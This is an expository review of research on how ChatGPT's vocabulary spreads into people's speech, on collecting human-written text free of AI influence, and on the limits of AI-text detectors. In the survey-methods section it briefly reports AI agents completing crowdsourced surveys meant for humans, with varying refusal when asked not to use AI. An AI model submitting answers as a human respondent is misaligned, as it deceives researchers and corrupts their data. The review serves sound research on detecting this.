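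Other words that ChatGPT favours also became more common. Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 rose faster after the release than before, relative to their controls, and the increase was statistically credible for 13 of them. The other eight declined, two of them credibly. On average, the 36 words gained about 7% a year on their controls, or roughly 11% after 18 months. The paper's figure of about 50% describes the words at their peaks. The average gain was more than twice what the researchers would expect by chance, and leaving out "delve" made little difference.

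Words that ChatGPT tends to remove didn't become rarer in speech, but "is" and "are" have declined in published abstracts as words typical of ChatGPT have become more common. The comparison is imperfect because the podcast analysis left out the most common words, including "is". Still, the difference is what one would expect if editing with AI both adds and removes words, while listeners and readers mostly pick up words they notice.

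Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024. By the winter of 2025–26, it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample drawn without regard to topic, though only the second drop is statistically significant, and just barely. Newer models had largely dropped the word by then, and when GPT-5 edits abstracts, it uses "delve" slightly less than the original authors did. If people had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to its old level, so a fall below that level suggests that some speakers now avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common than expected.

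### An experiment with ordinary synonyms

The podcasts can't show whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's speech. In April 2026 Yakura and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people, nearly all of whom had used a chatbot before. The participants played a guessing game with a GPT-4o chatbot. In each of twelve rounds they saw six pictures and had to work out from the chatbot's answers which one it was describing. Then they recorded a spoken description of that picture.

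The researchers secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use for nine things in the pictures. Some participants got a chatbot that always used "mug", "repair" and "fractured", while others got one that used "cup", "fix" and "cracked". Each word came up in four rounds. The researchers assigned the words at random, so any tendency to use the chatbot's word must come from the game and not from people's existing preferences.

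During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of cases and the alternative in 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, and with no chatbot present, they described three new pictures that together showed all nine things. They still used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%, a difference of about 36 percentage points before rounding. Finally, they saw nine more pictures and chose which of the two words they would prefer for each, picking the chatbot's word 63% of the time.

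The last effect looks much smaller than it is because the paper reports it as 13 points above an even split. The split was 63% for one word and 37% for the other, a difference of 26 points, which is the figure to compare with 36. When the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 had spotted the pattern, so deliberate imitation is unlikely to explain the results.

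The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence which words people use, but weaker evidence that the influence lasts, because it took place in one session and the researchers tracked adoption for only a few minutes after the game. The effect may well last longer, since *Lexical alignment persists across a 12 h interval*, a separate study of word choice, found that people still tended to use a conversation partner's words half a day later. But the experiment didn't test participants again the next day, or over the year or more that the podcast results cover.

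The setting also made adoption more likely. After the puzzles, participants described the new pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, so they may have stuck to words that had already worked in it. They had also said many of the words aloud during the game, and repeating a word can make it a habit. And the synonyms were all familiar words with no reputation as AI language. A person has no reason to avoid saying "mug" instead of "cup", but may avoid "delve" because it can sound formal or, since 2024, like ChatGPT.

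### Seventeen science and technology podcasts

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found less uniform results. The researchers collected 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, including *Lex Fridman* and *Radiolab*, and listened to a sample episode of each to check that people were speaking freely. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, excluding 2022 itself.

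They began with 34 words known to have risen in writing since ChatGPT, 20 of which occurred in the podcasts. On average these became about 23% more common, while 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve", rose by about 3%, which was not significant. The results for individual words varied:

| Word | Uses per million words, before 2022 | After 2022 | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
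| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% | Yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% | Yes |
| strategically | 1.74 | 3.27 | +88% | Yes |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% | No |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37% | Yes |
| significant | 39.74 | 46.63 | +17% | Yes |
| pivotal | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0% | No |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18% | Yes |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% | Yes |
| groundbreaking | 3.20 | 1.89 | −41% | No |

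The two studies' estimates for "delve", 47% and 44%, are almost the same, though the smaller study's result has sometimes sounded like a contradiction of the larger one. The smaller study has too little data on such a rare word. Its rates correspond to only about 31 uses before 2022 and 50 after. Even the significant rise in "boast" comes from roughly 9 uses before and 23 after.

The results for "crucial" and "groundbreaking" are harder to reconcile. Use of both words fell in these 17 podcasts, significantly for "crucial", yet they are among the words with the strongest evidence of acceleration in the larger study. The difference in method could explain this. Anderson and colleagues compare average use before and after 2022, whereas the synthetic control compares a word's use over time with that of similar words, so a declining word could show a gain just by declining more slowly. The samples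 also differ, and nobody has worked out which explanation is right. Until someone does, the average across many words deserves more trust than the result for any one word.

The mix of speakers also changed. Each podcast contributes the same number of episodes to both periods, but the later episodes of *Lex Fridman* were much longer, so that podcast supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% after. A word that its host or guests use unusually often would therefore seem to become more common even if nobody changed how they spoke. In the larger study, no podcast contributed more than 0.5% of the episodes, and removing the ten with the most uses of "delve" barely changed the word's rise.

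Anderson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change. They point out that many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022 and that there is no way to see what would have happened without language models. Juzek later told the Reuters Institute that "causality is really hard to show".

### Adapting to a chatbot and adapting to a person

People who talk to each other tend to adopt each other's words and style, usually without noticing, which psychologists call accommodation. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that people don't accommodate unusually strongly to chatbots, though one might expect them to if they are absorbing AI language.

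Her data come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT whose users agreed to share them. She took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and measured how each message responded to the one before it:

convergence = P(reply has a feature, given that the previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose a user includes a negative word such as "not" in 40% of replies overall, but in 48% of replies to messages that contain one. The score is 0.08, which is about what Blevins found for English-speaking users. She calculated such scores for classes of function words (pronouns, articles, conjunctions and so on) and for 100 common nouns. For comparison, she used everyday conversations from a collection called DailyDialog and technical support chats between users of the Ubuntu operating system. These are the average scores for English:

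| Whose replies | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| People talking to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.103 |
| ChatGPT talking to people | 0.068 | 0.442 |

People adapted their language to ChatGPT about as much as to other people, while ChatGPT adapted far more to its users. This imbalance appeared in all eight languages, but the comparison with conversations between people covers only English. Users did not adapt more strongly as a conversation went on. Another study, *Who Accommodates Whom?*, found that users' pronoun use became steadily more like GPT-4o's. Blevins notes that both findings can be true, because people who adapt a little at every turn can become more similar over time even if the rate stays the same.

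The comparison between ChatGPT and people is rougher than the table suggests, because the score depends on how often the previous message contains the feature. The formula above is equivalent to:

convergence = share of previous messages without the feature × (reply rate after messages with it − reply rate after messages without it)

If 95% of ChatGPT's messages contain an article, the score for articles can't exceed 0.05, however strongly users respond. ChatGPT's messages are long. Blevins's figures work out at about 430 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange in English WildChat, compared with 28 in DailyDialog and 40 in the Ubuntu chats. The function-word scores may therefore understate how much people adapt to ChatGPT. This problem affects the noun scores less, but they include words that people repeat only because both sides are discussing the same thing.

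The podcast results can still be right even if people accommodate equally to chatbots and to each other. Blevins measured whether a person's next message resembles the one before it, and didn't follow users after the chat ended. Yakura and colleagues looked for a change that outlasts the conversation. They don't claim that chatbots are especially able to cause one, and they describe the shift in their experiment as similar in size to those in conversations between people.

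ChatGPT is unusual in how many people talk to it. Suppose each conversation makes a person slightly more likely to use the other speaker's word for a drinking vessel. If half of that person's friends say "mug" and half say "cup", their influences roughly cancel out, but a chatbot that always says "mug" moves millions of people in the same direction. An ordinary amount of accommodation could then change the language as a whole.

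However, the experiment probably exaggerates the effect compared with ordinary chatbot use. The researchers instructed their chatbot never to adopt a participant's synonym, so any convergence had to come from the person. In WildChat, ChatGPT converged on its users' nouns about three times as much as they converged on its nouns. Someone who calls a thing a "cup" will often get "cup" back, and so has no new word to pick up. Users are more likely to pick up words they didn't supply, such as "delve" in a model's summary.

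The reason people accommodate may also matter. In older experiments, people reused a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as basic than when the screen presented the same computer as advanced. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, explain such findings by arguing that speakers try harder to be understood when their partner seems less competent. Modern chatbots are fluent, so people should have less reason to do this, which fits Blevins's finding that people treat ChatGPT much like a person. Wanting the chatbot to understand them also can't explain why participants kept using its words after it had gone. Yakura and colleagues attribute that to entrenchment, in which repeated exposure makes a word come to mind more easily.

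### Other explanations for the rise in speech

The most serious alternative explanation is that some podcast speakers were reading text written with AI. The classifier made mistakes about one time in ten, so some scripted conversations must remain. It also judged only about twelve minutes from the middle of each episode, while the word counts seem to cover whole episodes, since the 737,083 hours work out at nearly an hour each. The counts would therefore include advertisements and introductions, which hosts often read aloud, and ChatGPT would typically write a phrase like "in this episode we delve into" for an introduction.

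A small amount of scripted text could explain the whole 44% rise in "delve". If scripted passages accounted for a tenth of all uses of the word before ChatGPT, it would have to become 5.4 times as common in them. This is quite possible, since Kobak and colleagues found "delves" 28 times as common as expected in biomedical abstracts from 2024. Counting words only in the middle of each episode would be a simple test of this. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the Florida State podcasts have the same weakness.

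Studies of lectures are even more likely to pick up ChatGPT's own wording, because academics often speak from notes or slides that they may have written with it. Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise of "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Geng, Chen and colleagues, in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had become more common in presentations at machine learning conferences.

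Trends that began before 2022 explain the results of the larger podcast study less well than those of the smaller one. In the smaller study, the Florida State researchers chose words that had risen in writing after ChatGPT came out, so a word that was coming into fashion for unrelated reasons had a good chance of getting on their list. In the larger study, Yakura and colleagues chose words based on how ChatGPT edits text and matched each one with words that had the same history.

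They also repeated the analysis with false release dates. Use of the 36 favoured words accelerated at the real date but showed essentially no acceleration, on average, at 28 false dates set at least 18 months before ChatGPT's release. This makes a long-running trend unlikely, although the 28 periods overlap so much that they amount to far fewer separate tests. The acceleration was strongest with the date set at September 2023, ten months after the release. A delay is plausible if people need time to pick up words, but it also makes the link to the launch itself less precise than the paper implies.

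Changes in what people talk about could explain why some words became more common. Anderson and colleagues note that "align" probably rose partly because podcast guests now discuss whether AI systems are aligned with human values. "Surpass" rose in both studies, and since 2022 people who talk about technology have had many reasons to say that machines are surpassing humans. "Delve" and "meticulous" are harder to explain this way. Some uses of "delve" in early 2024 may have come from people discussing the word's new reputation, but that can't explain the rise of words few listeners would associate with ChatGPT.

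Finally, speakers may have picked up the words from other people, or from articles that ChatGPT helped to write. This would be consistent with the claim that ChatGPT's release changed how people speak, because the synthetic control estimates the release's total effect, both direct and indirect. It would mean that a person can absorb AI wording without using a chatbot. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a single source that never changed its preferred word influenced even speakers who had no contact with it. But the simulation assumes that people copy their neighbours, so it shows only that such spread is possible. To measure it, researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record both their AI use and what they read, which is the kind of study Anderson and colleagues call for.

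### How far the influence goes

The experiment establishes that a chatbot can change which of two familiar words a person uses, and that the effect lasts at least several minutes. The podcasts make it likely that ChatGPT also changed some people's spontaneous speech for a year or more. The changes in speech are small compared with those in published writing. A word that became many times as common in abstracts became perhaps 50% more common in conversation, and Anderson and colleagues take this contrast to mean that AI tools supplied most of the new wording in print. But people may also pick up more AI wording in their own writing than in their speech, since words like "delve" suit formal prose better. Even a change as small as the 17% rise of "significant" could inflate estimates of AI use that rely on common words.

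The podcast and WildChat results don't show whether people have started to use AI sentence patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y" more often, and em dashes can't be heard in speech. Blevins's function words are only an indirect measure of grammar. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) compared the complexity of people's sentences with that of their partners'. In some conversations between people, the two became more alike over time, especially when the speakers had a task to do, but the study found no significant convergence with language models. It did find a relationship when it compared different measures of complexity with each other, but this is harder to interpret as imitation. Older research, summarised in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, found that people copied the syntax of computer partners more than that of human ones, so short-term copying of a chatbot's grammar can't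 be ruled out.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that sentence structure in scientific papers has changed since 2022, but it does not establish the cause. A model may have written some of the sentences, so the change alone does not show that people have picked up AI wording themselves.

There is even less evidence on whether people pick up the way chatbots build an argument, such as listing considerations on both sides before reaching a mild conclusion. Using the same words doesn't imply deeper coordination. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of language models settled on shared ways of referring to things as they repeated a task, but mixed pairs did not.

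*Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which writing assistants biased toward one side of an issue shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the views they held afterwards. Those assistants suggested opinionated text while people were writing about the issue, so the experiments don't show that someone who picks up "meticulous" from a chatbot also picks up its opinions. Neither the podcast study nor the synonym experiment tested this.

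## Collecting text and answers that people produced without AI

Researchers who need human writing can use text from before chatbots (a frozen reference), have people write under supervision without AI, or let people work as they normally do, chatbots included. These samples suit different questions because they differ in how much AI influence they contain:

| Sample | AI assistance | Wording absorbed from AI | Main weakness |
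|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | None | None | Its topics and style age |
| New work under supervision | None, if the supervision works | Yes | The setting is unusual and expensive |
| Work done as usual | Yes | Yes | The two influences are mixed together |

A frozen reference works best when researchers can repeat the original task. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) had 724 summaries that people wrote of medical abstracts for a study published in 2019, so they gave new participants the same abstracts to summarize. Many questions have no usable older version. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) wanted to repeat an existing privacy survey, but many papers left out the full questionnaire or the results for each question, so they wrote a new survey about drones.

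Opinions also change over time. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a comparison of models' answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more "dehumanizing" language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. If people gave milder answers to the same questions today, the cause might be AI or a change in politics.

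Supervision stops people from using AI, but they still bring their vocabulary with them. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, call this "residual spillover". They expect participants to use some AI wording out of habit and to avoid other phrases because they sound like AI. A supervised sample is therefore the right one for finding out how people now write by themselves. It also supplies a figure that published text can't, the current frequency of a word in writing that people do alone. With the same task in all three forms, subtraction separates the two influences:

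human drift = supervised share − frozen share

effect of AI assistance = usual share − supervised share

Suppose 10% of summaries contained at least one model-typical feature in 2021, and today the share is 30% when people write under supervision and 35% when they work as usual. Changes in people's own writing then account for 20 percentage points of the increase, and AI assistance accounts for 5. This assumes that the three groups contain similar people and that supervision doesn't itself change how they write.

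A sample meant to predict what a teacher or an editor will receive should consist of work that people did in their usual way. They should also have had their usual incentives, because incentives affect how people use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants with an incentive to be original produced more varied AI-assisted writing than participants with an incentive to write well technically.

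### How often paid participants use AI

Much of the human text in research comes from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had MTurk workers summarise abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a text classifier, that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In July 2023 a larger team gave 168 people on Prolific the same kind of task without mentioning AI, and estimated that 33% to 35% used one. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries as AI when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker hadn't. The classifier had no information about copying, so this difference is good evidence that it was detecting real AI use.

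Another widely quoted figure, 34%, is the share of about 800 Prolific users who told Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero that they had used language models to help with open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey, about a quarter of participants did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very often, so the share of AI-assisted answers in a typical survey would be well below 34%. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Men, newer members of the platform, and Black, Republican and college-educated participants were more likely to report using AI, so AI use could distort comparisons between groups.

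Xu and Malkin measured AI use more recently, in a five-minute survey in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of using AI if they said so or showed certain patterns of copying and pasting. By this standard, they suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%).

The sample was so small that the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The 8% is also not evidence that AI use there has fallen since 2023, because giving a few opinions takes less effort than summarising a medical abstract in 100 words, and the two studies detected AI use in different ways. The MTurk figure may not represent ordinary workers, since 40.8% of those participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

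These estimates concern people who get help from AI, but AI agents can also fill in a whole survey with little or no human involvement. The evidence on how often this happens is conflicting. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected likely agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere, and even those looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots. However, Prolific funded the study, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sean Westwood objecting that outsiders can't check the company's detection tool.

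*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by contrast, found that 6% to 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The studies used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. Careless people might also fail such tests, and they are probably more common online than in a supervised room.

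### What researchers notice and what they do about it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers, 44 had seen participants use language models. Because this figure counts researchers who noticed it at least once, it is weak evidence of how many participants do it. Researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey.

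The 44 researchers most often relied on an AI-like writing style (28) and unusually fast completion (28). Some noticed overly fluent or generic answers (19), close similarity between different workers' answers (14), formatting marks (14) or a resemblance to known model output (13). Nine had heard about the AI use from the workers, and only five had used a detector.

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected some AI use, and 31 of those had taken precautions. The most common were warnings (21) and attention checks (19), which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had added CAPTCHAs. Half of the ten who expected AI use but took no precautions didn't know which ones to take. The paper's abstract gives the impression that this was true of half of all the researchers.

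When they suspected AI use, 25 of the 44 excluded the answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and 6 kept them as ordinary data. Some did more than one of these. Seventeen rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, while 13 took no action against anyone.

Fast completion is a doubtful sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, participants suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is also largely between platforms, because 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk and only 8 of the other 153 participants did. The study's other comparisons have the same problem. For example, 16 of the suspects wanted to have dinner with a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the others did. These look like a chatbot's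 answers, but some of the difference could be due to the platform.

### Asking people not to use AI

The best evidence on safeguards comes from the second experiment in Veselovsky and colleagues' Prolific study, with 720 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine combinations of a request and an obstacle. The indirect request asked for "the best human generated responses possible", while the direct one told people not to use ChatGPT or other AI and said that the researchers would be monitoring for it. These are the classifier's estimates of AI use:

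| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle reduced AI use by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect overall. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little. A direct request alone reduced self-reported use from 15.8% to 3.0%, which suggests a bigger effect, but some of those people may have stopped admitting their use rather than stopped using AI. Of the 31 workers the researchers caught with strict rules, such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 said they had used AI.

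The direct request may also have made the writing worse. Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those written after the request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms. Part of this drop could reflect less AI use, if the classifier had missed some AI-assisted summaries. But the request may also have changed how people wrote, which would be a problem for anyone who wants an ordinary sample of human writing.

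Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, and their rules flagged none of them, compared with four in the group that did not get this request. The difference is too small to show that the request had an effect. However, such a request can deter some AI agents. In tests from February 2026, a Claude agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for answers without AI. A Perplexity agent completed the ordinary survey 21 times and the version with the request 7 times, and a Gemini agent refused both versions every time.

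Another approach is to tell people that a detector will check their work. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work and gave them all a chatbot and a tutorial that encouraged them to use it. Twelve also saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. The notice didn't forbid AI or mention any penalty.

Both groups relied heavily on the chatbot. Tabach scored each piece from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the chatbot's messages, where 1 means the writer submitted a message unchanged. The median score was 0.978 without the warning and 0.953 with it. Several warned writers gave up on the chatbot and no unwarned writers did, but the groups were too small for a useful significance test.

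Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. The paper treats the 1,999 choices as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, because they concern only 41 texts by 21 people. Without one warned writer who never used the chatbot, the figure drops to about 52%. The experiment gives no reason to think that mentioning a detector is enough to get unassisted writing, and it didn't test whether a ban would work.

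### Technical obstacles and keystroke records

Disabling paste makes AI less convenient to use, but it also removes one of the best clues that someone has used it. When Xu and Malkin disabled paste for 51 people on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI. This estimate can't be compared directly with the earlier 83.7%, which relied mainly on paste records. Data quality got worse, with 29.4% of participants giving useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 13.7% had no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the page's scripts. The Claude agent completed this version of the survey as often as the ordinary one.

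Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. For the main study, they added CAPTCHAs, a hidden instruction that only a program would read, and a block on copying and pasting. In that study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. The researchers introduced these measures all at once and without random assignment, so it isn't clear which one helped. A few people who passed the checks still gave identical nonsensical answers.

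Showing the task as an image measurably reduced AI use in 2023, when people had to retype an abstract to get ChatGPT's help with it. Chatbots can now read screenshots, so that result is probably out of date.

Keystroke records are more useful because they show how text got onto the page, whatever its style. In Xu and Malkin's study, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once where the survey allowed it, so doing so isn't suspicious by itself. The researchers therefore flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for each open-ended question. This rule would miss someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it in, and it would wrongly flag someone who drafted every answer in a word processor. Asking people directly would not have replaced these records, because all 150 Prolific participants,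 including the five the rule flagged, said they hadn't used AI.

Keystroke timing could help detect retyped answers. People composing text tend to pause longer where the content is more complex, while people transcribing it type more evenly. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, reports a correlation of 0.35 to 0.55 between complexity and pause length when people compose, and below 0.15 when they transcribe. In a test with 4,971 writers, the method reached an AUC of 0.83, which means it would correctly rank a pair of one composed and one transcribed text 83% of the time. The method could help estimate how common transcription is in a large sample, but it is too unreliable to exclude individuals. It also can't show whether the writer's ideas came from a chatbot.

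### Watching people write

An in-person session prevents AI use most directly, since someone can see what is on the screen, but people may behave differently there. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 students, randomly assigning them to use a language model or not. Online participants often browse other websites, but these students didn't, and some submitted chatbot answers several paragraphs long without shortening them. The researchers concluded that the session was a poor imitation of online work.

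In-person samples are also typically less diverse, as a Prolific researcher told Retraction Watch, and people unwilling to work without AI may not take part. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions or spoken answers as alternatives. Spoken answers are harder to produce with a chatbot, but they can't replace a written sample because people speak differently from how they write.

### Excluding people because they sound like AI

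When researchers discard answers that sound like AI, they filter their sample by the same style they want to measure. Some of the people they exclude wrote without AI but picked up its wording from reading it, or have always written that way. The remaining sample then resembles writing from before chatbots, whether or not people's writing has changed.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose 240 people summarise an article online, of whom 200 write alone and 40 secretly use a chatbot. As in the earlier example, a model-typical feature appeared in 10% of human summaries in 2021 and now appears in 30% of the summaries that people write alone. It appears in 60% of the chatbot's summaries. One research team excludes three quarters of the summaries that contain the feature. Another ignores style and uses paste records, which identify three quarters of the chatbot users and nobody else.

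| Sample | Written alone (with a feature) | Written by chatbot (with a feature) | Share with a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 (60) | 40 (24) | 35% |
| After excluding by style | 155 (15) | 22 (6) | 12% |
| After excluding by paste records | 200 (60) | 10 (6) | 31% |

Excluding by style lowers the share to 12%, close to the 2021 figure, but the true share for people writing alone is 30%. The team would have done better to exclude nobody. It removed 45 people who had done their own work and only 18 who hadn't, and left more than half of the chatbot's summaries in the sample.

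In practice, the mistakes are harder to see because nobody knows for certain who used AI. Two raters in Xu and Malkin's study judged answers by how they read. They accepted 11 participants whom the paste and self-report rules had flagged, and suspected six whom the rules had not. Most of these six were on Prolific, where people tended to give better answers, so the raters may have suspected some of them for writing well.

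Automated methods can have the same problem. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) had language models answer the survey questions, then scored each participant's answer by its similarity to the closest model answer. Using four surveys from 2021 as a fixed baseline, it found more apparent AI use after ChatGPT's release. But similarity to model output would also rise if people had picked up the models' wording. Veselovsky and colleagues trained their classifier on human summaries from the 2019 study, so it could also mistake such people's writing for AI output, although people had had little time to change by July 2023.

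*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) looks for patterns across all of a participant's answers, because detectors built for long texts work poorly on short ones. This gives the detector more evidence, but if the patterns are stylistic, it may still flag people who write like AI without using it.

### What to record about each sample

Later users of a sample need to know when people wrote the texts, which may be long before publication. Velutharambath and colleagues collected answers over seven months, long enough for new models to come out during collection. For a reference sample that stays fixed, the date of writing is the main evidence that chatbots didn't influence the texts.

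They also need to know how closely the writers were supervised. "Written without AI" could mean that someone sat in the room with them, that the software blocked pasting, or that the instructions asked them not to use a chatbot. The exact wording of those instructions matters because the direct and indirect requests had different effects.

Researchers should ask participants which AI tools they used for the task, and whether they used them for grammar, ideas or whole answers. Promising that the reply won't affect payment helps, though some people who used AI will still deny it. Recording participants' everyday AI use is useful even in a supervised session, because researchers can then compare the unaided writing of people who use chatbots often with that of people who rarely do. A difference wouldn't prove that chatbots changed anyone's style, but it would be a reason to investigate further.

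Researchers should also record every exclusion rule, when they chose it and how many people it removed. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing the results before and after exclusions, which requires keeping the excluded texts. In the invented example, reporting both 35% and 12% would show readers how much the result depended on the exclusion rule.

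## Checking a detector against present-day human writing

Developers usually measure a detector's false-positive rate on text from before ChatGPT's release, because they can be confident people wrote it. But universities and publishers use the detector on new text, and if people now write differently, the old rate may no longer apply. The most direct way to find out is to test the detector on recent text known to be written by people.

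### Why some errors are unavoidable

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the human texts that a detector labels as human and the AI texts that it labels as AI. A detector can't do well on this measure by calling everything human, because it would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, give the highest value that any detector can reach:

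balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. For any collection of possible texts, there is a probability that an AI text belongs to it and a probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all collections. If people and models produce every text with the same probability, TV is 0 and no detector can do better than random guessing. TV is 1 only if no text could come from both.

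The limit follows from this definition. The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so the difference between its recall and its false-positive rate can't be larger than TV. Balanced accuracy depends only on that difference:

balanced accuracy = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

If TV is 0.9, the best possible balanced accuracy is 95%.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the same limit in terms of overlap, which is 1 − TV. A better algorithm can get closer to the limit but can't pass it, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need. A longer text can raise the limit because it contains all the evidence in a shorter one and usually more. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors are much less accurate on short answers.

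The limit also depends on whose writing is in the comparison. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language write differently. AI text also varies with the model and the prompt. A detector's result on one set of texts may therefore not hold for others.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *Human Texts Are Outliers* that human text is more varied than AI text. They used a language model to represent each text in a large dataset as a list of numbers. The average distance between two human texts was 0.47, compared with 0.30 between two AI texts. They also prove that a detector can be almost perfect on its training data and still make far more errors on a wider range of human writing. The proof shows only that such detectors exist, so a particular product would need testing to see whether it is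 one of them.

### How a small shift can multiply false positives

Suppose a detector gives each text a score. Human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0, and AI scores follow one with a mean of 4. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, so the detector flags 1% of human texts and 95.3% of AI texts.

Now suppose that people's writing changes and the mean human score rises, while the AI scores stay where they were:

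| Mean human score | False positives at the old threshold | Best possible balanced accuracy | Threshold that restores 1% false positives | Recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 2.33 | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 96.0% | 2.83 | 87.9% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 93.3% | 3.33 | 74.9% |

A shift of one standard deviation in the human scores makes false positives about nine times as common, because the threshold lies far out in the tail, where there were very few human texts before the shift. Human and AI writing would still be easy to tell apart on average, and the best possible balanced accuracy would fall by only about four points. Someone who looked only at accuracy could therefore easily miss the increase in false positives.

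The developer could bring false positives back to 1% by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss a quarter of AI texts instead of about one in twenty. The developer would also need recent human text to know that scores for human writing had changed.

### Ten years of change before chatbots

Ren and colleagues wanted to measure how much such changes affect real detectors, but they had no large collection of recent text that they could be sure people had written. So they imagined that language models had become popular just after 2010, leaving developers with only human text from 2010 or earlier to train on. They could then test the detector on abstracts from 2010 to 2020, which people had written. For the AI examples, they had present-day models rewrite the abstracts.

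The detector was a small language model trained to label single sentences as human or AI. It correctly labelled 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so its false-positive rate rose from about 14% to about 27%. The increase matters more than the rates themselves, which are high partly because a single sentence contains so little evidence. They are therefore a poor guide to the error rate for a whole essay.

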